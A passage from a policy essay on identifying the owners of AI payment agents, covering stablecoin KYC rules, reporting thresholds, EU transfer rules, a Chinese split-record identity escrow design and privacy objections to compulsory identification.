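The seller might face identity checks later. Redeeming its USDC with the issuer could create an account, and the agencies ask whether their rule should say more about such cases. Most small sellers will probably go to an exchange instead, because many issuers deal directly with only a few large companies.

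This makes the exchange the most important checkpoint, both for the developer who funds an agent and for the seller who cashes out. Yet its federal duty to identify customers may be lighter than the issuer's. FinCEN explains that money transmitters, a category that includes many US exchanges, don't have to run a customer identification program. They must still have procedures for verifying customers as part of their anti-money-laundering controls, and must collect particular details for certain transactions. Large US exchanges do ask for identification at signup, but they have more legal discretion than a bank does.

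### The dispute over the secondary market

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, supported issuing the proposal but doubts that it goes far enough. In a statement reprinted in Global Relay's *Agencies propose rule to implement GENIUS Act requirement*, Barr says it is "far too easy for bad actors to evade these restrictions". He concedes that some crypto firms have anti-money-laundering duties in their home countries, but says a buyer can get stablecoins in markets without identity checks. He plans to weigh the public comments on extending the rule to secondary-market activity.

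The comments, due by 21 August 2026, divided largely by industry. The Clearing House, which the largest US commercial banks own, and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, generally supported the framework. But their *Joint Comment Letter on Customer Identification Program Requirements for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) asks regulators to clarify what secondary-market firms must do. According to Stablecoin Insider, the two groups want crypto firms that open customer accounts for stablecoin activity to have to run identification programs too. The American Bankers Association also wanted stronger rules and equal treatment of all financial institutions, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

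The Blockchain Association, a crypto trade group, supports limiting identity checks to direct transactions between stablecoin issuers and their customers (The Block, *Blockchain Association backs Treasury's proposed GENIUS Act rules for stablecoin issuers*, 2026).

Both sides have money at stake. Stablecoins compete with bank deposits, so banks gain if their new rivals bear the same compliance costs, while crypto firms save money if they don't. The banks still have a point about exchanges, because a system that checks identity only at entry and exit shouldn't apply a looser standard at the entry point most people use. But their request wouldn't bring the one-cent purchase under the rules either, because it covers firms that hold accounts, and an agent that pays a seller from its own wallet has no account with any crypto firm.

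As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued a final identification rule. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, finished its other GENIUS Act rules on 21 October. The OCC left AML and sanctions duties for a separate rulemaking with the Treasury, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

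Congress has discussed agents only briefly, as one part of a broad House Financial Services Committee hearing on the economy on 2 September 2026. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* reports that Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, argued that a legally traceable person must stand behind any agent in finance. He said the first question when two agents meet is "Who the heck are you?" Bryan Steil, a Republican from Wisconsin, asked whether the smart contracts that settle payments between agents need more work. Tarbert said they did and that the industry was in the "early innings".

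Tarbert came close to Foster's view in written testimony, stating that agents do not remove the need for legal identity and human accountability, and that tracing a payment is no substitute for identifying a customer. This is a notable concession from Circle, since most USDC holders never identify themselves to the company. But Tarbert did not propose an identity check when an agent pays. Answering Foster's question would require something an agent can show to another agent, which identity records held by an exchange don't provide.

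### Thresholds thousands of times too high

Reporting thresholds are another reason checks where money enters and leaves will seldom identify an individual purchase. US money transmitters must collect identifying information for transfers over $3,000, and sometimes verify it. The US version of the Travel Rule, which requires firms to pass sender and recipient details along with a transfer, has the same threshold. This threshold is about 11,300 times the average x402 payment. All the commerce that passed the strict test in Hodge's study for TRM Labs adds up to about 50 transfers of $3,000.

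The $3,000 rule applies to each transfer separately, whereas a money transmitter must identify a customer whose cash transactions together exceed $10,000. An agent could therefore make 100,000 average payments, worth about $26,000 in total, without any of them coming near the $3,000 threshold.

FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had planned to cut the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers to $250, and FinCEN had proposed a similar cut for the Travel Rule. The agencies withdrew both plans on 9 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The change would have made little difference for agents, because $250 is still more than 900 times the average payment.

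A month earlier, FinCEN (2026) had cited the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda in withdrawing a proposal that bore more directly on agents' wallets. The proposal would have required financial institutions to verify customers, keep records and file reports for certain transactions with unhosted wallets, the regulators' term for self-hosted ones. It would have applied where money moves between a wallet and a regulated firm, which is where this approach depends on good records.

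Supporters can reply that thresholds for single payments matter less if the exchange identified the customer at the start, since the ledger records the small payments and the exchange has the customer's name on file. This is right when an investigator is working backwards from a known harm. It helps less with detecting the harm, because there may be no regulated firm watching a payment between two self-hosted wallets.

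### Is a facilitator a money transmitter?

The facilitator is a firm that watches most x402 payments. It is unsettled whether it counts as a money transmitter. If it does, it would have to register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious activity.

US regulations define money transmission as accepting money or a substitute for it from one person and passing it to another person or place. A facilitator can argue that it accepts nothing because it never holds the USDC. FinCEN's 2019 guidance on crypto businesses supports this reading. Under that guidance, a company that only adds a second signature to a customer's self-hosted wallet is not a money transmitter, even though the payment cannot go through without that signature.

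The argument for treating a facilitator as a money transmitter is that facilitators are in the business of getting money from buyers to sellers, and many sellers would not know how to collect it without them. The federal crime of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business also has broader wording than FinCEN's regulations, covering transfers "by any and all means". In 2024 a federal judge in New York held in the case against Roman Storm that this crime does not require control over the money. Storm was a developer of Tornado Cash, software that hides where crypto came from.

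FinCEN's June proposal doesn't resolve the question. Its definition of a "digital asset service provider" includes businesses that transfer digital assets to third parties for profit and excludes those that validate transactions or operate a ledger. A facilitator's work falls between the two. The proposal also uses the definition only to determine which of an issuer's own activities create accounts, so it would not give an independent facilitator new duties. A facilitator that pooled payments and sent each seller a weekly total would be a clearer case, because it would hold other people's money.

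Even if a facilitator counted as a money transmitter, it would not have to collect a name for a one-cent payment, which is far below the $3,000 threshold. Its new duties would mostly be to monitor payments and report suspicious ones. This monitoring could be valuable, since the facilitator sees thousands of small payments together and can often tell what each one bought.

### The European Union has no minimum for transfers

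The EU takes the same basic approach but requires more of the firms where money enters and leaves. Its rules for issuers of dollar stablecoins began to apply in 2024, before comparable American rules did. Since 30 December 2024, Regulation 2023/1113 has also required crypto firms to send details of the payer and the payee with transfers of any size that they handle.

When a customer withdraws money from an EU exchange to a self-hosted wallet, the exchange must record the sender and the recipient. If the withdrawal exceeds €1,000, the exchange must also assess whether the customer owns or controls the wallet. A developer who moves €1,500 to an agent's self-hosted wallet therefore has to show a connection to it, and the exchange's records link the wallet to a name before the agent buys anything. A €50 top-up would not require that proof.

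The regulation covers only transfers in which a crypto firm takes part, so it does not apply when an agent pays a seller directly. It might apply when a facilitator is involved, because EU law treats moving crypto from one ledger address to another on a client's behalf as a regulated service, and a facilitator arguably does this for the seller. If so, the facilitator could need the buyer's details even for a one-cent purchase, because the EU has no equivalent of the $3,000 threshold. It is unclear whether an exemption for purchases made with a card, phone or similar device would cover an agent's wallet. The facilitator's legal status therefore matters more in Europe, where it could determine whether anonymous purchases through a facilitator are lawful.

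From 10 July 2027, Regulation 2024/1624 will forbid banks and crypto firms to keep anonymous crypto accounts or accounts that make transactions harder to trace, including through coins built for privacy. Crypto firms will have to identify customers even for one-off transactions below €1,000. The ban on accounts covers those that a firm holds for a customer, so people will still be able to use self-hosted wallets. It won't apply to companies that only supply wallet software and have no access to the keys.

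### Freezing an address

Circle can freeze USDC because the token's smart contract includes a list of blocked addresses that only a key under Circle's control can change. To freeze a wallet, Circle adds its address to the list. The contract then rejects any transfer to or from that address. The USDC stays in the wallet, and Circle can lift the block later.

The same check applies to x402 payments. If a frozen agent tries to buy market data, the facilitator's simulation of the transfer fails, and a seller that waits for the result can refuse before doing any work. Neither the seller nor the facilitator has to know about the freeze in advance.

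The GENIUS Act requires issuers to obey lawful orders and to have the technical ability to do so. In April 2026, FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office proposed that issuers also be able to block or freeze transactions that violate US sanctions. FinCEN says it does not intend its narrow definition of an account to limit the duty to obey lawful orders. An issuer could therefore have to freeze a wallet whose owner it was never required to identify.

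USDC accounts for 99.6% of the value of x402 payments, so an order to its issuer, a single American company, can cut a wallet off from almost everything on sale through the protocol. Doing the same through a register would require the cooperation of many small sellers. But the order blocks only that wallet, so a person who controls several can keep buying with the others.

A freeze also doesn't identify the owner, because it requires only an address. An owner with a large balance may reveal their name by contesting the freeze, but the owner of an agent's wallet holding four dollars can abandon the money and open another wallet for free. The freeze may also come too late, given how soon most new x402 wallets start spending.

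US courts already handle money without a named owner. FinCEN's proposal cites a 2025 case, *United States v. Approximately 225,364,961 USDT*, in which the government sought to confiscate stablecoins that it linked to investment fraud. Tether, Circle's larger rival, issued the coins. The case is named after the property because in such proceedings the government sues the property and doesn't need to charge a person. FinCEN also cites the prosecution of a person sentenced to 46 months in prison for a role in a scam that converted $36.9 million of victims' money into stablecoins. Investigators can identify the money's owner when the sums justify the work, but few would do it for a one-cent purchase.

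Freezing works only while agents use tokens whose issuers obey US orders. At the September hearing, Tarbert warned that without US rules, agents might turn to dollar stablecoins from offshore issuers. The GENIUS Act restricts sales of foreign stablecoins in the United States, and an August 2026 Treasury proposal would extend liability under the Act to exchanges (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*). The proposal would make offshore tokens harder to buy from an American exchange, but it would do less to stop an agent with a self-hosted wallet from accepting them as payment from someone abroad.

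## The case for an owner who is verified but hidden

An agent that earns offshore tokens and spends them abroad may never deal with a firm that knows its owner's name. A credential the agent carries would still lead to the owner, however the agent pays. Registration provides such a credential, but it can also reveal the owner's name to people who don't need it. A third approach keeps the credential but hides the name. Someone verifies the owner, and sellers and platforms learn only that the owner has been verified.

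A seller of one-cent market data has little use for a buyer's name, but it may want to know that a court could find the agent's owner if the agent did damage. A seller that can match a name to a wallet address can also look up the wallet's other payments on the public ledger, past and future. An investment firm's purchases might show which companies it is studying, and a patient's might show an illness. If sellers collected names, thousands of small ones would also have to keep them safe from hackers.

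Identity escrow hides an identity from counterparties but lets a lawful authority recover it. Cryptographers have worked on such schemes since the 1980s. The AULA register, which keeps owners' names from the public, is a simple version. But its registrar holds the complete record, so a single dishonest employee or successful hack could expose every owner. A Chinese system for AI agents is meant to avoid this by dividing the record between two government agencies.

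### Two agencies with half the record each

The system's designers, who include the founder of Red Date Technology and staff of the public bodies involved, described it in July 2026. Red Date, a Hong Kong company, owns part of the venture that operates the system. Outsiders cannot inspect the software, so the details below rely on the designers' account.

The Ministry of Public Security, which directs China's police, holds the identity records. It has run a national online identity service since July 2025, and the app had over 16 million downloads that month, according to TechNode's *China rolls out national online ID card platform* (2025). People can use the service to prove who they are to a shopping site without entering their national ID number. The regulation behind it, 公安部's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), provides for a number and a certificate that correspond to a real person but contain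 no readable identity information.

The State Information Center, part of China's economic planning agency, holds the agent half. A third body, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages the country's .cn web addresses, gives each agent a public address that looks like an email address.

The system works like this:

1. The owner opens the State Information Center's app, which passes them to the ministry's app. The ministry verifies the owner, partly by scanning their face. It does this once per person, however many agents that person later runs.
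2. The ministry confirms to the Center that the person is real and sends a pairwise reference, a code for this person that only the two agencies share. Any other organisation would get a different code for the same person, so it could not match its records with the Center's. The Center then issues the owner a decentralised identifier (DID), which its holder controls with a private key.
3. The owner installs the Center's connector software alongside the agent, on their own computer or cloud account. The agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one with the Center. In return the Center issues a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that others can check without contacting the issuer. It ties the owner's DID to the agent's key.
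4. When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, the connector generates a new proof from the credential. The proof shows that a verified owner stands behind the agent, but it omits the DID and the pairwise reference. The service checks the proof and keeps it.
5. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can take the service's record to the Center and order it to hand over the pairwise reference. The authority then orders the ministry to match that reference to a person.

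| Party | What it holds | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The pairwise reference and the owner's legal identity | The agent |
| State Information Center | The pairwise reference, the owner's DID, and the agent's key and address | The owner's legal identity |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | Anything about the owner |
| The service the agent calls | The proof and the agent's address | The DID, the reference and the owner's identity |
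| Legal authority | Both halves, after two separate orders | |

For a company, the Center checks the national register of organisations instead of asking the ministry.

This protects owners better than a single database with strict access rules would. A hacker who copied the Center's files would find agents but not their owners' names, and the ministry's files list the names but not the agents. Sellers have no names to leak or sell. Even a court order against every seller in China would produce only agents' addresses and a history of their calls.

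### No sign yet of a launch

The designers planned to open the system to the public in the third quarter of 2026. Neither they nor the agencies appear to have announced a launch or published results by early December. A platform for registering and looking up agents' identities opened on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. But *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (科技日报, Science and Technology Daily, 2026) does not name the platform's operator, so this may be another system. The only evidence that the divided record works in practice is the designers' statement that it was running in internal tests.

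They said in advance that they would report how many agents and owners had joined, how often authorities had traced someone, and at least one failure. They also promised not to present zero traces as a success, because it could equally mean that hardly anyone was using the system. However, some of these figures are government data and may never be released.

China has meanwhile started several other identity schemes for agents. In July, organisers of a meeting on new national standards handed out more than 2,000 identity codes, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经). A government research institute began trials of its own identity network in Beijing and then, on 18 September, in Xiamen, according to *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) in the Xiamen Daily (厦门日报). CNNIC has also joined Alibaba Cloud in a platform that combines web addresses, certificates and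 a log that shows any tampering. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) does not list the State Information Center or the police ministry among the participants.

None of the three reports mentions hiding owners by splitting the record. CNNIC's part in a second platform suggests that China has not settled on the hidden-owner design, even among the bodies that helped build it.

### Does a victim need a name?

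Someone might hold an agent accountable by inspecting how it made a decision, lowering its reputation, blocking harmful actions beforehand or attributing its actions to a person afterwards. The designers' main argument is that only attribution carries legal force when an agent's actions have legal consequences.

The clinic that lost its booking system shows why it is attractive to verify owners but keep them hidden. Prevention has already failed, so the clinic needs someone to sue. An explanation of why the agent rented too many servers doesn't compensate the clinic, and a bad rating does little harm to an owner who can start another agent.

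But some legal remedies work without identifying the owner. The US government can pursue the money itself, as it did in the USDT case. The clinic might have a claim against the hosting company if that company had ignored warnings. In Britain, a body funded by motor insurers compensates victims of untraced hit-and-run drivers. A similar fund for harm by agents, or the bond that Werbach proposes, could pay the clinic while the owner remained unknown.

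A narrower version of the argument still holds. A fund can compensate the victim, but it can't make an unknown owner pay or stop that owner from doing the same thing again. Doing either requires someone to connect the action to a person.

The Chinese system also gives the state, rather than the victim, the power to make this connection. The clinic could go to court itself to get an exchange's records, but here it would have to get a legal authority to start a trace. The designers defend this by arguing that curious sellers and data brokers could also use any private route to an owner's name. That argument is persuasive for a clinic with large losses, since an authority would probably act, but it is weaker for a buyer cheated out of $40, whose case the authorities may not want to open.

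Hiding owners also weakens the other kinds of accountability. A seller can ban an agent, but the owner can link a new one and return the next day unrecognised. The designers' partial solution is to block the pairwise reference, which cuts off all the owner's agents at their next checked call without revealing who the owner is. The Center may do this only when an authorised government agency formally asks, so sellers cannot exclude a bad customer themselves. The designers have not said which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal.

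### How closely to record an agent's actions

An identity system could record a proof when an agent opens a session, for every call it makes, or for every message it sends. Recording proofs more often makes it easier to show which actions were the agent's, but it also exposes more of the agent's activity to more people.

The designers chose to have agents give one proof per call to services that ask for it. Agents can also sign individual messages, though the designers had not yet confirmed whether the public version would sign the messages' contents. Suppose an owner's $50 deposit pays for 190 purchases from sellers that demand proof. The sellers then hold 190 proofs with the same agent's address. Each seller can see everything the agent has bought from it, and sellers that pool their records can see everything the agent has bought from any of them.

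The resulting profile describes an agent without naming its owner. Its contents will sometimes reveal the owner, as when an agent books appointments for one household or trades for one firm, and no identity system can prevent that. Asking for only one proof per session would leave fewer records to pool, but an investigator might be unable to show which of a thousand requests in that session came from the agent. Giving the agent a different address for each seller would make pooling harder, but other agents could no longer find it at one stable address.

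The State Information Center can assemble a broader profile than the sellers can. All of a person's agents share one pairwise reference, so the Center can group them, and a single order to the ministry would reveal the name of the person behind the whole group. Giving each agent a new reference would prevent this. The designers acknowledge this option but point out that it would make an owner with many agents harder to block or trace.

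Even the best records miss some harm. In the clinic's case, the proof would cover the agent's rental of the servers but not the traffic that later overloaded the booking system, so the clinic would still need the hosting company's ordinary logs to connect the two. If an agent shares its key with helpers it starts, the proof won't show which of them acted. And if the hosting company never asked for a proof, the clinic could trace the rental only to a wallet address, as is the case now.

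### Both agencies answer to the same state

Chinese authorities can lawfully order both agencies to give up their halves, as the designers acknowledge. No technical control would stop an improper order. The owner receives no notice of a trace made in legal proceedings. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can combine the two logs to review a complete trace, because anyone who did would hold both halves of the record. A pattern of abuse could therefore go unnoticed for years.

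In criminal cases, the division between the two agencies is weaker than it looks, because the ministry that stores the owners' identities also directs the police, who are likely to be the ones requesting the information. The police would need to go outside their own ministry only for the half of the records about the agent.

The designers consider identity escrow appropriate when owners have more to fear from companies than from the state, and when courts credibly constrain whoever can order a trace. Without that constraint, they advise against using escrow at all. They decline to say whether China meets both conditions, but Chinese police can generally authorise their own searches and demands for evidence without asking a judge, which makes the second hard to meet. A country with stronger courts would have a better claim to meet both if it copied the design, perhaps with a court holding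 one of the halves.

Cryptography could make improper traces harder still. In a threshold scheme, the credential contains the owner's name in encrypted form, and several parties each hold a share of the key. Say that a court, a privacy regulator and a lawyers' association hold one share each, and that any two are enough. In a toy version, the secret key is the number 5. Whoever sets up the scheme draws a line on a graph that has a height of 5 at zero and rises by 3 with each step:

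height = 5 + 3 × position

The court gets the line's height at position 1, which is 8. The regulator gets the height at position 2, which is 11, and the association gets the height at position 3, which is 14. Any two points determine the line, so two parties can extend it back to position 0 and recover the 5. A single point is useless, since lines through it can have any height at position 0. Real schemes use very large numbers and let the parties decrypt one name together without assembling the key.

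The designers concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than theirs. Under their scheme, anyone who copies both agencies' databases can identify every owner at once, whereas under a threshold scheme, keyholders have to take part in each trace if their shares are well guarded. But the designers object that institutions across the country would have to look after key shares for decades and replace any that were lost, and that legitimate traces would fail if too few keyholders were available. A threshold scheme would also have meant rebuilding the police ministry's service, which already returned pairwise references.

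They add that the state would probably appoint the keyholders anyway. This is their strongest objection in a country like China, but it is weaker where a regulator or professional body can refuse a government request and expect a court to support the refusal.

### Letting the owner decide what to disclose

The EU avoids a central tracing power by letting users choose which details to disclose. By the end of 2026, member states must offer a digital identity wallet, usually a phone app, that stores signed credentials from governments and other issuers.

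To make this possible, the issuer runs each detail, such as the name or nationality, through a one-way scrambling function together with a random number, then signs the list of scrambled results. A user who wants to prove their nationality sends the seller only that detail and its random number, so their name stays scrambled. The seller runs the two through the same function and checks that the result is on the signed list.

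The Chinese system's designers have three objections to using this model for agents. An owner can choose to disclose nothing, so accountability becomes voluntary. Nobody can approve each disclosure for an agent that makes thousands of purchases. And the model has no built-in way to identify an owner who refuses to cooperate after something goes wrong.

The first objection also applies to their own system, because Chinese law does not currently require owners to link their agents. In both systems, sellers put pressure on owners by turning away agents without a credential. The second objection looks solvable, since an owner could set a standing rule for what an agent may disclose, much as an AP2 mandate sets in advance what it may buy. The third is serious because, after the damage, the clinic has only the information the hosting company asked for at rental, and the owner has a strong reason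 to stay silent.

The wallet has privacy problems of its own. A credential in the current formats carries the same signature from its issuer every time the user shows it. Two sellers that compare signatures can tell they had the same customer, and an issuer that saw a purchase record could recognise its own credential. EU law forbids issuers to track users without permission, but the formats don't prevent it. Issuers can hand out batches of single-use credentials, which stops sellers from matching them, but the issuer can still recognise each one.

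The EU built its wallet for people and businesses, so an owner would still need a way to extend their identity to an agent. The US company Proof offers x401, a protocol that lets an online service ask an agent to prove a person's identity. Biometric Update's *Age of agentics prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* quotes the company's claim to have the first live implementation. A seller could require this proof for a large sale but not for a one-cent purchase.

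The agent also needs its own identifier, which such a credential can refer to. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a DID that the agent's software creates from its own public key. They reject identifiers that resemble email addresses because those depend on a central registrar and assume one lasting account, whereas anyone can copy or retire an agent in seconds. They also propose a signed delegation that ties the agent's actions to a responsible human for a limited time.

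The Chinese system uses both kinds of identifier, a DID for the owner and an email-like address for the agent. *DID-Based Service Discovery, Authentication, and Authorization Framework for MCP Agents* (Xu, 2026), a draft from the telecoms company China Mobile, offers a choice between DIDs that consist of a key and DIDs that rely on a web domain. A key-based DID, like a wallet address, is free to create and needs no permission. It also reveals just as little about who controls it until a trusted issuer links it to a person.

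### Proving something without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An owner can use one to prove that they know a secret key without sending it. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 2 and 23, and the owner's secret is 7. Dividing 2⁷ by 23 leaves a remainder of 13, which is the owner's public key.

1. The owner picks a random number, 4. Dividing 2⁴ by 23 leaves 16, and the owner sends 16 to the seller.
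2. The seller replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The owner works out 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, divides it by 11 and sends the remainder, 3. (The number 11 appears because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.)
4. The seller divides 2³ by 23, and then 16 × 13³ by 23. Both leave 8, so the seller accepts the proof.

An impostor who doesn't know the 7 could prepare a convincing answer only by guessing the challenge in advance. The seller can't extract the 7 from the answer because the random 4 masks it. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret number from the public key either.

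More elaborate proofs do the same for a whole credential. A seller that must avoid customers in a particular country could ask for proof that a recognised issuer has verified the owner as resident somewhere else. The seller would learn nothing more, and two proofs from the same owner would share no signature, which would fix the wallet's problem with repeated signatures. Such a proof alone would leave the clinic with nobody to sue, but the owner can also attach their name in encrypted form and prove, without showing it, that it matches the name on the credential. The keyholders of a threshold scheme could then decrypt the name if a court ordered it.

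Proof-of-personhood credentials reveal still less. They show that the holder is a real person who has not already enrolled, but not who that person is. World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues them to people who let a device photograph their irises. If a data seller gives every customer 100 free queries a day, someone running twelve agents could claim 1,200 by presenting each agent as a separate customer. With a World credential, each agent presents a code that the owner's software derives from a personal secret and the seller's name. All twelve agents present the same code, so the seller gives them 100 queries in total. Another seller would see a different code, so the two could not match their customers.

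A personhood credential makes it possible to count owners without identifying them, which is useful against people who each pose as many. It does little for the clinic, because World doesn't ask for a legal name, so no court could order it to produce one.

### How the uses could grow

A tracing power created for serious crime may later be used for minor offences, private disputes or routine surveillance. Splitting the record does not prevent this, because the law determines which orders the agencies must obey.

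Recent Chinese experience gives some reason to worry that hidden names will not stay hidden. Online platforms in China have long had to verify users' real names but could usually keep them private. Then the largest social media platforms, including WeChat and Douyin, began requiring accounts with more than half a million or a million followers to display their owners' names. According to Biometric Update's *China's project to verify real-name digital ID leans into national blockchain ambitions*, this coincided with an earlier identity project, RealDID, in which the police ministry worked with a national blockchain network that the State Information Center helps to run. Platforms could display the names because they had already collected them. A seller in the new system does not have the owner's name, which is a real safeguard, but a change in the law could require the agencies to supply it.

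Participation could also become compulsory in practice. The police ministry's identity service is officially voluntary, but The Paypers' *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns* reports that 67 platforms already supported it. A law-school representative wrote in a police publication that the service reduced the personal data collected during trials by 89%, while users on the social network RedNote suspected that it would make monitoring easier. Both could be right, since the service may reduce what platforms learn about their users while increasing what the state learns.

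Something similar may happen with agents. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China's state-backed payment association, guided by the central bank, issued industry guidelines with a "know your agent" mechanism. If payment firms start requiring a credential, an owner who declines one will have few places to spend money, even if no law requires one.

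The designers suggest an independent oversight body with enforcement powers, expiry dates for tracing powers, and regular reports of how many traces the authorities make, but the system they describe includes none of these. The reports would be the easiest to add, since the Center and the ministry could each publish their own total without combining records. A large gap between the totals would also be a sign that something was wrong.

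### When the agent is abroad

The credential is much less useful outside the country that issued it. Suppose the clinic is in Germany and the agent has a Chinese credential. The German hosting company can check the signature if it recognises the State Information Center as an issuer. But a German court can't order the Center or the police ministry to disclose anything. It would have to ask the Chinese authorities for help, and they can take months to respond and may refuse. Countries have not yet agreed on recognising agents' identities. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), an update for European standards bodies, notes that there is no international consensus even on how to manage them.

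If a Chinese authority instead asks Germany to identify the owner of an agent that offended the Chinese government, Germany has good reason to refuse. The designers accept this and argue that a country with strong legal protections must not honour requests from a country without them unless its own courts would have allowed the trace. They predict that the market for agents will divide along that line, with credentials working among countries that trust one another's courts and counting for little elsewhere.

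An exchange's records are also hard to obtain from another country, but large exchanges have customers and offices in many countries, so they have something to lose by ignoring a foreign court. The police ministry has no such reason to comply. A German hosting company that wants someone to answer for damage might reasonably ask an agent with a Chinese credential for a deposit, just as it would ask an agent with no credential.

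## The case against compulsory identification

If the German hosting company would ask for the same deposit with or without a credential, it might gain nothing by asking who owns the agent. Opponents of compulsory identification build on this point. They would let sellers ask for a name and let buyers refuse, but they don't want a law requiring every agent's owner to identify themselves.

Few opponents of compulsory identification want to abolish identity checks. Coin Center, a US research and advocacy group for cryptocurrency policy, accepts that exchanges and stablecoin issuers should screen their own customers. In comments to the US Treasury, Coin Center (2025) opposes extending this screening to people who use self-hosted wallets or pay one another directly. It argues that the Bank Secrecy Act governs financial institutions, "not private persons acting on their own behalf". This position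 would exempt an agent that buys market data from its own wallet. In practice, it is close to checking identity only where money enters and leaves the cryptocurrency system. The two sides disagree about whether to add more checks when those prove insufficient.

### What forty small purchases reveal

Suppose a woman in a US state that bans abortion asks an agent to find out where she could get one legally, what the journey would cost and how the law might treat her afterwards. If she subscribed to a search service, her card statement would show one monthly charge. An agent that pays per request might make forty purchases in an evening, from sellers of clinic listings, legal information and bus timetables. Each purchase would stay on the public ledger, so paying per request would leave a record of what she had looked up.

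The ledger alone doesn't identify the person behind an address. In December 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, objected to FinCEN's proposal on self-hosted wallets because it would have supplied that person's name. The proposal, which FinCEN withdrew in October 2026, would have made crypto firms keep records of certain transfers over $3,000 and report those over $10,000. A name recorded for one large transfer would also have exposed every small payment from the same address. The EU's ownership check on withdrawals above €1,000 already has this effect on an agent's wallet.

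EFF wants online payments to offer the privacy of cash. During the Hong Kong protests, people queued to buy underground tickets with cash so that electronic records would not place them at the scene. The campaign group Fight for the Future commissioned an audit of private payment tools for organisations including abortion funds, bail funds and disaster-relief groups (Holland, 2025, *Report Release & Call To Action*).

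Governments have used payment records against people who did nothing that most democracies would call a crime. According to the Human Rights Foundation, Binance gave Russian officials the identity and transaction history of a user who had donated more than $700 in cryptocurrency to Ukrainian causes, and the authorities charged the donor with financing terrorism. Coin Center says that Chinese authorities used transaction data to pick out Uyghurs in Xinjiang for detention, and that Canada, without going to court, ordered banks to freeze protesters' accounts. Both groups are advocates, and neither gives an example involving an AI agent. Their examples involve records held by banks and exchanges, so they are as much an argument against existing checks as against a new register of agents.

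Leaving out the owner's name doesn't make a purchase private. Stantchev (2026) points out in *Hardening x402* that the web address, description and stated reason in a payment message may each contain a name or an email address. The seller and the facilitator both receive this information, usually without a contract limiting how they use personal data. EU data-protection law allows firms to process only the personal data they need. Stantchev built a filter that removes such details before the agent pays, and tested it on 2,000 synthetic payment messages. At the best setting, 97% of what the filter flagged was personal data, but its combined accuracy score implies that it missed about one personal detail in six.

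Coin Center would go further and move stablecoins to blockchains that hide the payer, the payee and the amount. The woman would then be safe even if someone learned her wallet address. But the clinic whose booking system went offline would no longer be able to trace the payment from the hosting company's records back to an exchange. No choice of ledger gives the woman all the privacy she wants and the clinic all the evidence it wants.

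### Records in somebody else's hands

American constitutional law gives payment records little protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an unlicensed whiskey distillery obtained a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from two banks without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not protect the records, because the suspect had voluntarily given the information to the banks. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Congress responded in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, but *The right to be left alone*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a securities practitioner, complains that the Act's exceptions leave customers little protection once a regulator is investigating.

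*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) gave privacy advocates a better precedent. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies. By five votes to four, the Court required a warrant for seven days or more of such records. The Court reasoned that these records reveal a person's life in detail and that a phone produces them without its owner doing anything beyond carrying it.

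The Institute for Justice (2021), a US public-interest law firm, applied that reasoning to FinCEN's proposal on self-hosted wallets. Coin Center's *Comment to FinCEN and OFAC on PPSI AML/CFT and Sanctions Program Requirements* applies it to the GENIUS Act, arguing that people don't agree to expose a dossier of their beliefs and associations merely by paying on a public blockchain. The comparison is closer for agents, because an owner who never sees the individual purchases has hardly volunteered information about them, though a court might reply that the owner chose to fund the wallet and start the agent.

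In its 2025 comments, Coin Center adds that the third-party doctrine could at most cover an issuer's own customers, because someone who only receives USDC has given its issuer, Circle, no information. Coin Center compares monitoring such people to making a car dealer install a tracker that follows every later driver.

Courts have been slow to accept these arguments. *Carpenter* itself did not overrule *Miller*. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that investigators don't need a warrant to get transaction records from a crypto exchange. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a Coinbase customer's challenge to the tax authority's collection of records on more than 14,000 customers.

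A warrant requirement would make it harder for police to get an exchange's files, but it would not end identity checks. The Fourth Amendment limits how the government obtains a record, whereas KYC rules require a private firm to create it. The Supreme Court upheld that duty in 1974. Justice Lewis Powell, who later wrote *Miller*, agreed but warned in a passage that EFF quotes: "Financial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs."

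Opponents of compulsory identification have support from Hester Peirce, a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a speech at Berkeley in August 2025, she questioned whether financial firms should report suspicious activity and large cash transactions on the present scale, according to Payment Expert's *A rare call for less surveillance from inside the SEC* (2025). Blockworks' *A regulator’s radical defense of privacy* quotes her saying that government must "guard jealously" Americans' ability to use technologies that protect privacy.

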